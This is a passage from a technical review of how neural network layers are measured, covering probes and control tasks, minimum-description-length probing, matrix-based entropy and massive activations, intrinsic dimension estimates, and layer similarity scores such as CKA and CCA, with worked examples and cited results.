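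Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that, for decoder families of limited complexity, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. For one family of linear decoders, with weights and vectors of limited size, their bound has no separate term for the number of units. Goldfeld and colleagues needed billions of samples for a comparable guarantee about mutual information in a very small network.

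Usable information doesn't have to rise with depth, because a later layer can make information harder to decode than it was in an earlier one. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a language model's own output step to each layer and measured how well it could read the answer to a question. The usable information rose over some of the layers, then levelled off or fell before the end. The study did not fit a new decoder to each layer, so a fall may only mean that the format changed. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different dip, at 40–60% of the depth, where probes did poorly on meaning and the particular words had the most influence.

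### How powerful a probe should be

A probe with enough parameters and training data can learn any labelling of the inputs, as long as their representations differ. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's success comes from this ability. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model with a word-embedding layer and two further layers, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

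| Probe on ELMo's first layer above the embeddings | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but more than 20 points better on random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

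Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead recommended using the most accurate probe available, however large. They took the goal of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a concept C and a representation T. A probe's expected loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, I(C;T) ≥ H(C) − loss, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They also objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

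They point out an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT, a widely used transformer. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves.

Pimentel and colleagues tested what context adds by comparing BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of entropy, and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText. BERT did better in five of the eleven languages they tested and slightly worse in the other six. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because its vector also identifies the word. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information, so despite their size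 they partly measured how easy it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recognised this problem and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

The definition of usable information includes the choice of probe, which removes much of the disagreement about probes. A large probe comes closer to measuring all the information present in a layer, while a linear probe measures what weighted sums can extract. The next layer also starts with weighted sums, so a linear probe is the better guide to what that layer could readily use. Testing whether the layer does use this information requires interventions.

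Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. Its accuracy was 74% on random tags, about 20 points lower than on real ones. This made it seem the least selective probe tested, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that it makes no difference whether the control randomises the labels or the representations.

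### Counting the cost of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that includes the effort of finding the answer. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. With K possible labels, she can always send each one in log₂ K bits. A trained probe makes the message shorter, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But Bob needs the same probe, so the description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels plus the number needed to get the probe to him.

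With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, and both of them train identical probes on it. She uses her probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two classes, and the first 100 take 100 bits. If the next 300 take 0.5 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. At another layer, the probe might learn more slowly and need 0.9 bits per label in the middle block before reaching the same final loss of 0.2 bits per label. The total would then be 490 bits.

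The variational code directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and adds a penalty for how far training moves the weights' distribution from one that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that need little precision add few bits to the total.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with both codes, and the results largely agreed. On the embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Of the ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave the random tags a shorter description length.

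Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a related part-of-speech test on the first layer above the embeddings, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for a copy with random weights above the embeddings. The online code was 192 kilobits for ELMo and 294 for the copy. These totals depend on the size of the dataset. As the number of labels grows, the extra bits used while the probe is learning are spread over more of them, and the code length per label approaches the probe's final loss, so a comparison of layers should use the same labels for each.

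### Floors and ceilings

A probe may also score well because something trivial in the input predicts the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a vector from a model's written reasoning recovers the answer. Patching works more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the study shuffles the success labels among vectors from the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes outperform their controls.

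In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score from the full input. Each score is an R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for.

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Each study came with its sampling variance, but the models had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. Garg then probed for the total precision of the evidence, on a log scale, which depends on both kinds of variation. When the data changed so that sampling noise dominated, the largest model's probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the representation still captured about the same share of the available information. The data had become less informative, so the ceiling on the score fell from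 0.82 to 0.47. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 82% afterwards.

Garg also re-examined four well-known studies that claimed to find geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and users' demographics in language models. Some of the claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text alone, but the input text largely explained others.

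### Recovering a layer's own input

Researchers can also train a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For example, a 3×3 patch with 128 channels has 1,152 numbers, which 128 filters turn into 128 numbers. Spiridonov and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output, using one patch from each of 40,000 images, and defined recoverability as the R² of the reconstruction on 8,000 other images.

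In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from near 1.0 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79. Each value describes a single step, so a recoverability of 0.1 in the last layer does not mean that a tenth of the original image remains there.

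Depth was a less consistent predictor than effective compression. This is the number of principal components (independent directions of variation) that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers with 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs show the effect:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compression | 6.9 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
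| Recoverability | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse. The correlation between depth and recoverability was weak in networks that alternate between different kinds of layer, such as ResNet-50 (−0.28), but strong in those that repeat one kind. In VGG16 it was −0.97, and in GoogLeNet depth predicted recoverability better than effective compression did (−0.81 against −0.55).

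Training made little difference on average. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and fitted a new decoder to the same patches. They tested 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images. In 10 of the 13, the trained layers were slightly less recoverable than the random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and was −0.003 in ResNet-50.

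Small averages can hide opposing effects. An encoder's singular vectors are the directions it reads and writes, and its singular values are how strongly it scales each direction. Copying a trained layer's singular vectors into a random layer raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks, but copying its singular values lowered recoverability in all 13, as did matching how often each trained unit is active.

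Recoverability depends on the decoder, which is one reason it differs from Shannon information. In layers that actually compress their input, larger decoders recovered more, so the linear score is a lower bound on what a better decoder could achieve. Recoverability is closer to usable information. Xu and colleagues showed that for linear decoders that predict with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information equals R² times the total variance, up to the choice of units.

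R² also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. Suppose the input has one direction with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, and each output has noise of variance 0.01. A layer that keeps only the high-variance direction has an R² of about 0.91 and carries ½ log₂(1 + 100/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits. A layer that keeps only the ten low-variance directions has an R² of about 0.09 but carries about 33 bits.

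Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random filters on Gaussian inputs modelled on the patches of four ResNet18 layers, where they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise. In 6 of 16 comparisons, the filters with higher recoverability carried less information. In three of the four layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, yet in two of those three, the trained filters had higher recoverability when the noise was low.

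## The spread and dimension of representations at each depth

A layer of 4,096 units produces vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, but those vectors may vary along only a few directions. Two kinds of measurement describe this variation without labels or decoders. Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over perpendicular directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally. Their results for language models at first seem to conflict, since studies of entropy describe the middle layers as compressed, while studies of intrinsic dimension find a peak in intrinsic dimension there.

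### Matrix-based entropy

Suppose N vectors form the rows of a matrix Z. The eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between all pairs of rows, divide the vectors' total squared length among perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the matrix-based entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four equal shares (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) give an entropy S of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power S gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

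This entropy measures how evenly the vectors' squared length is spread across directions, not how much information they hold. Suppose a layer has equal squared length along four directions, and the next layer stretches one of them by a factor of ten. The squared length along that direction grows by a factor of 100. The shares become 100/103 ≈ 0.97 and three times 1/103 ≈ 0.01, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24. The stretch is invertible, so it leaves mutual information unchanged, and a linear probe could undo it. Only rotating the vectors or rescaling them all by the same factor is sure to preserve the entropy.

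The result also depends on which vectors form the rows. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) distinguish prompt entropy, whose rows are the token vectors of one prompt, from dataset entropy, whose rows are the average token vectors of different prompts. Suppose there are four prompts, each with a single vector shared by all its tokens, and these four vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Prompt entropy is then 0 bits and dataset entropy is 2 bits. If each prompt instead contains all four vectors equally often, prompt entropy is 2 bits, but the prompts have the same average, so dataset entropy is 0 bits.

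### A drop at mid-depth

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy at every layer of three language models. In Pythia-410M, an autoregressive transformer (one trained to predict each token from those before it), the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end. It stayed high throughout BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state, entropy varied less across layers than in Pythia. The drop was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training, while the earliest layers stopped changing early in training.

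The middle layers also produced better vectors for whole texts. Skean and colleagues tested each layer on 32 text classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the middle layers discard low-level noise while keeping what the tasks need.

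Image models showed a similar division. Four vision transformers without autoregressive training became steadily more accurate up to their final layers, whereas AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had the entropy drop and an accuracy peak in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes this pattern, whatever the type of data.

In Pythia-410M, entropy and several related measures also correlated with task scores from layer to layer. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that change direction in the middle of a network will correlate. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks were only mildly compressed. Strong compression appeared after the model added them to the residual stream, which suggests that the addition causes the compression.

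### How one token can lower the entropy

In many language models, a few units take on enormous values, called massive activations, at one or a few tokens, usually including the first. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that a single token with massive activations is enough to produce the drop in entropy.

Let x₀ be the large vector and M its squared length, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors xᵢ. The largest eigenvalue of ZZᵀ, written σ₁² because it is the square of the largest singular value of Z, equals the greatest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. The direction of x₀ is one candidate, so the largest eigenvalue must be at least the total along x₀:

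σ₁² ≥ M + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ = M + αR

Here θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, and α is the average of cos² θᵢ, weighted by squared length. It is 0 if all the other vectors are perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie along it. The eigenvalues add up to M + R, so the largest share is at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

For a given largest share, the entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the number of directions in use. This gives the upper bound

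S ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

If one token vector has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, then M = 10,000 and R = 99, so even with α = 0 the largest share is at least 10,000/10,099 ≈ 0.990. With r = 100, the entropy is at most 0.079 + 0.065 ≈ 0.14 bits, and it equals this bound if all 100 vectors are perpendicular. The table shows how the perpendicular case changes as the first vector grows and the other 99 stay the same.

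| Length of the first token | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.64 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 4.30 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 bits |

The 99 ordinary tokens are as different from one another in the last row as in the first, so a very low prompt entropy doesn't show that the model has compressed the text. It also doesn't describe the next layer's input, because most current language models normalise each token's vector to a standard length before a block processes it. Normalising the vectors in this example restores the entropy to 6.64 bits.

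Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the explanation in six models. The norm of the first token's representation rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and the entropy dropped at the same point. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the upper bound almost equaled the measured entropy. The bound depends on little besides that norm, so the first token accounts for nearly all of the drop there.

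They also removed what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector is normally at least a hundred times longer than the others, but after the removal it stayed within twice their length. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They give these values in bits, although elsewhere they plot entropy as a fraction of its maximum.

The intervention also removed the model's attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. Normally 85% to 100% of heads met this criterion, but none did after the intervention. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and the drop in entropy disappeared only when the team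 removed all of them.

### Mix, compress, refine

From these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed that a language model works in three phases:

- **Mixing**, in roughly the first 20% of layers. Attention is spread widely and combines information from many tokens.
- **Compression**, from about 20% to 85% of the depth. The massive activation is present, entropy is low and many heads attend mainly to the first token. These heads add almost nothing to the stream, because the vector they copy from that token is close to zero. This may prevent excessive mixing, which would make all the tokens' vectors alike (rank collapse, the subject of a later section).
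- **Refinement**, in the last 15%. The other tokens' vectors grow until the first is less than ten times as long, entropy recovers, and heads focus on particular positions such as the previous token.

The proposal is meant to explain why different tasks favour different layers. On a set of school science questions, linear probes did best at 25% to 75% of the depth. When the researchers instead applied the model's own output step to each layer, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until about the middle and then rose until the last layer. But part of this rise may reflect only a change of format, as in the similar test by Yuan and colleagues. The phase boundaries are also loose, since the mixing phase lasts only one layer in some models.

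More recent work has separated massive activations from attention sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. In the table, lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Attention sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
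| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and before it only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function applied to each unit separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sinks therefore don't require massive activations. In models with standard normalisation, a token with a massive activation becomes a nearly constant vector once normalised, which makes it easy to attend to. This would explain why removing the activation from a trained Llama 3 also removed its sinks. A network trained with another kind of normalisation creates sinks in a different way.

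The entropy bound follows from algebra, so these experiments don't affect it. But they do weaken the idea that a language model needs the compression phase, because a massive activation defines that phase, and models with far smaller activations predicted text just as well.

The origin of massive activations may also explain why BERT lacks the drop. In an autoregressive model, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this map pushes the token towards a direction that an early MLP block greatly amplifies. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Late blocks then cancel these values by adding their opposites. BERT has no position that can attend only to itself.

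Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, followed the first token through Qwen3-4B, which has no special start marker. After a single early layer produced the massive activation, the token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. Because the vector hardly changes between prompts, it carries little information about the text. The drop in prompt entropy is mostly due to this token, so it is poor evidence that the middle layers have filtered out noise.

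### Whether the low-entropy layers are the most semantic

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reproduced the separate finding that middle layers perform well, using the same 32 tasks and larger models. Layers at 25% to 75% of the depth outperformed early and late layers by 10% to 20%.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* disputes that the layers with the lowest entropy represent meaning best. Its main test compares an original sentence with a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With averaged token vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, and models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in later layers.

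Scores on classification, retrieval and similarity tasks showed the same dip, close to the point of lowest entropy, and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Reranking scores barely changed with depth, while clustering scores generally improved. As in Skean and colleagues' study, the final layer wasn't always the best choice, but here the best layers came later, after entropy had begun to rise. The two studies used different models and partly different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

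KaLM, one of the models tested, lets every token attend to every other. Its prompt entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, but its performance still dipped. Low entropy therefore can't be the cause of the dip in that model, and prompt entropy is a poor guide to which layer to use.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

Points on a circle vary along two perpendicular directions, so their matrix-based entropy is 1 bit and their effective number of directions is 2. The angle alone locates each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. More generally, a set has intrinsic dimension d at a point if the share of the data within a small distance r of that point scales as rᵈ.

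The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data are evenly spread over that small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball of radius r₂/m has (1/m)ᵈ of that volume, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is then 1/d, and the estimate is

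d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

where the sum runs over all N points. An average logarithm of 0.5 gives d = 2, and an average of 0.05 gives d = 20. In high dimensions, the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

TwoNN is a special case of a maximum-likelihood estimator that uses the distances to k neighbours. Another variant, GRIDE, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 16th and 32nd. This helps because noise can dominate at very short distances and curvature at long ones. Researchers try several scales and look for a range in which the estimate is stable.

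### A peak in the estimated dimension

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to image classifiers and found that the estimated dimension rose over the early layers and then fell, a pattern known as the "hunchback".

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for such a peak in five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They took 20-token passages from three collections of text, represented each passage by the vector of its last token, and applied GRIDE to sets of 10,000 passages. The estimated intrinsic dimensions were on the order of tens. In four models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

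They used two controls to check whether the peak reflects something the models have learned. In the first, they shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into passages, which preserved token frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. The estimated dimension then stayed low in every layer. In the second, they measured Pythia at different stages of training. The untrained network had no peak, but one emerged and grew during training.

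The information that probes could decode changed at about the same depth. Sentence length and the particular words in a sentence became harder to decode going into the peak. Probes for scrambled word order and out-of-place words reached their best or near-best accuracy within the peak and stayed fairly constant afterward. The accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers also levelled off there.

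Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better (the rank correlation between the onset of the peak and prediction error was 0.65). This is suggestive at most, because the 15 combinations of model and text collection involve only five models.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, object that the rising part of these curves can't show a rise in intrinsic dimension. A function f is Lipschitz if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L:

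‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Linear layers, ReLU, pooling, residual additions and the usual normalisation steps all satisfy this. (Attention needs separate treatment, because standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded.)

A layer f with Lipschitz constant L maps every point within distance r of x to a point within Lr of f(x). If the share of data within r of x shrinks like rᵈ, the share within Lr of f(x) can't shrink faster. L doesn't affect the exponent as r approaches zero, so the dimension after the layer is at most d. Intrinsic dimension therefore can't increase with depth, much as mutual information can't under the data-processing inequality.

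Nearest-neighbour estimators give values that are too low in high dimensions, so researchers have often treated their results as lower bounds that are still good for comparing layers. Schulte and Rügamer point out that this defence also fails, because if the estimate rises where the true value cannot, the error must change from layer to layer. Measuring each image class separately did not help, because the estimates for single classes in a ResNet-34 also rose.

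A language model's inputs are finite sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. These sequences form a countable set, so their representations have dimension zero in every layer. The published curves of dimension across layers must therefore come from the estimation method, as with mutual information in deterministic networks.

The theorem describes what happens as distances shrink to zero, but the estimators work at the distances between actual data points. Suppose 100 points are scattered over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001. They are about 0.01 apart along the strip, so the width hardly affects which points are neighbours, and TwoNN gives a value near 1. A layer that stretches the width by 1,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch. The entropy of the variance also rises, from almost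 0 bits to 1 bit, because the stretch gives both directions equal variance.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Schulte and Rügamer measured neighbour distances between the last-token vectors of 10,000 prompts in versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. For example, if the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours grow from 1.0 and 1.2 to 5.0 and 5.2, the dimension estimated from their ratio rises from about 5 to about 25.

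The number of units can't explain why the estimated dimension changes with depth, since it is the same in every layer, and the average angle between the vectors hardly changed. The vectors did grow longer, but scaling them all by one factor would leave the ratios unchanged. Matrix-based entropy followed a curve very similar to that of the estimated dimension, rising in the early layers and falling later. Judging by this resemblance, the estimates probably track how widely variance is spread over directions. Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal account of the connection to future work.

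This largely resolves the apparent conflict about the middle layers. A model can have both the peak and the drop because the peak appears across the last tokens of many prompts, while the drop appears across the tokens within one prompt, where the massive first token dominates. The choice of rows may also explain why disordered text has opposite effects on the two measures. Random tokens raised prompt entropy in the early layers of Pythia-410M, whereas shuffled text lowered the estimated dimension across prompts.

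Cheng and colleagues' control results hold regardless of what the estimator measures. The peak is still absent for shuffled text and untrained networks, and grammatical and semantic properties still become easy to decode at about the same depth as the peak. On Schulte and Rügamer's reading, last-token vectors from different passages differ in the most directions at these layers. But the estimates can no longer be treated as counts of the coordinates a layer uses, and a rise in them is not evidence that a layer created new ones. Some recent work still takes the estimates at face value. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026), for example, cites them as confirmation that a language model's internal vectors lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface.

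## Comparing one layer with another

The obvious way to compare two layers is to pair off their units, but there is no correct pairing to find. If we swap two units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function, so a unit's place in the list means nothing. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls this a lack of natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. Layers can also differ in width, and what one unit does in the first layer may take dozens in the second. Researchers therefore usually compare whole representations. (A later section follows individual learned features between layers.)

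### What a similarity score should ignore

A useful score for comparing two layers must not change when the units in either layer are reordered. It is less obvious which other changes should leave the score the same. Mutual information is unchanged by any invertible recoding, which is too permissive because all of a network's layers can then count as identical.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score that ignores every invertible linear map fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With ten inputs and ten or more units, some invertible linear map carries almost any arrangement of the ten vectors onto any other, so the score can't tell them apart. The reason for ignoring these maps is that the next layer's weights could undo them, but the researchers argued that scale matters,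 because training is fastest along directions of high variance and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions.

They concluded that a similarity score should stay the same when a layer's representation is rotated, reflected, reordered or rescaled as a whole by one factor, but should change when individual directions are stretched.

### Centred kernel alignment

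Their score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each layer, then compares the two patterns. Let X and Y hold the vectors that two layers give to the same n inputs, one row per input, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between all pairs of inputs, if we read each table as one long vector. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity, such as one that decays with distance.

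In the three-bit example, the first layer stores b₁ and b₂ and the second stores only b₁. With bits written as +1 and −1, there are four cases:

| Case | First layer | Second layer | Dot products with case 1, first layer | Dot products with case 1, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

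Multiplying the last two columns entry by entry and adding up gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4. The other three cases also give 4 each, for a total of 16. The first table has length √32 and the second has length 4, so CKA = 16/(4√32) ≈ 0.71.

### Canonical correlation and neighbour-based scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weighted sum of units in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer runs out of directions. One common score is the average of the squared correlations. CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, so it behaves very differently from CKA when a layer stretches one direction:

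| First layer stores | CKA with the second layer | CCA with the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, b₂ | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10b₁, b₂ | 1.00 | 1 |
| b₁, 10b₂ | 0.01 | 1 |

CKA in effect weights each match between directions by the variance along them. Two variants of CCA partly do the same. SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before computing the correlations, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the layer.

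Kornblith and colleagues tested the similarity scores on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best CCA variant 15.1%. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every method did reasonably well and CCA was among the best, so CKA's advantage depends on the architecture.

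CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which of two layers has lost information, but linear regression can. In the example above, the first layer predicts all the variance of the second, while the second predicts only half the variance of the first.

Information imbalance makes a similar comparison using only the order of neighbours. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in layer A and note that neighbour's rank in layer B, where 1 means it is the nearest there too. The score is

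Δ(A→B) = (2/n) × average rank in B

The score from A to B is near 0 if closeness in A predicts closeness in B, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. Suppose that for 1,000 inputs the average rank is 5 going from A to B and 200 going from B to A. The scores are then 0.01 and 0.4, which suggests that B kept only part of what determines the neighbours in A. The more common mutual nearest-neighbour score is symmetric. It is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its k nearest in the other.

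### What similarity maps show

Computing CKA for every pair of layers gives a square map of how similar the layers are. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. At eight times the depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of linear probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In a ResNet with 62 layers, the map looked like a grid, because the vectors after each residual addition resembled one another but not the vectors inside the blocks. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different depths and found that the extra layers were in effect inserted between the old ones.

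Networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

Transformers show blocks of similar layers. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found them in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, looked for boundaries where a layer's row in the map differs sharply from the row before. They found several in Qwen3-4B, which had two large blocks in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the layers were alike except the first and last.

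Some of this similarity is unavoidable in a residual stream. If a layer adds an update one-tenth as long as the vector it receives, the vector turns by less than 6 degrees, regardless of what the update encodes.

### How the scores mislead

Wide layers and few inputs push CKA up. When a layer has many more units than there are inputs, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. Each input is then similar only to itself, in both layers, so the two tables look the same. For two unrelated layers of d independent Gaussian units, the expected score works out at roughly d/(d + n). With 4,096 units, that gives:

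| Number of inputs | CKA between unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower. Still, Goel and colleagues averaged each layer's data down to 32 rows before computing CKA. A uniform baseline wouldn't create boundaries between blocks, so the blocks they found may well be real, but the high similarity within them is weak evidence.

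A few dominant directions can also largely determine the CKA score, as the stretched example shows. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar mainly along their largest directions. In the layer before the output, there were about ten of these, which is also the number of classes. The many smaller directions have little effect on CKA, although later layers may use them.

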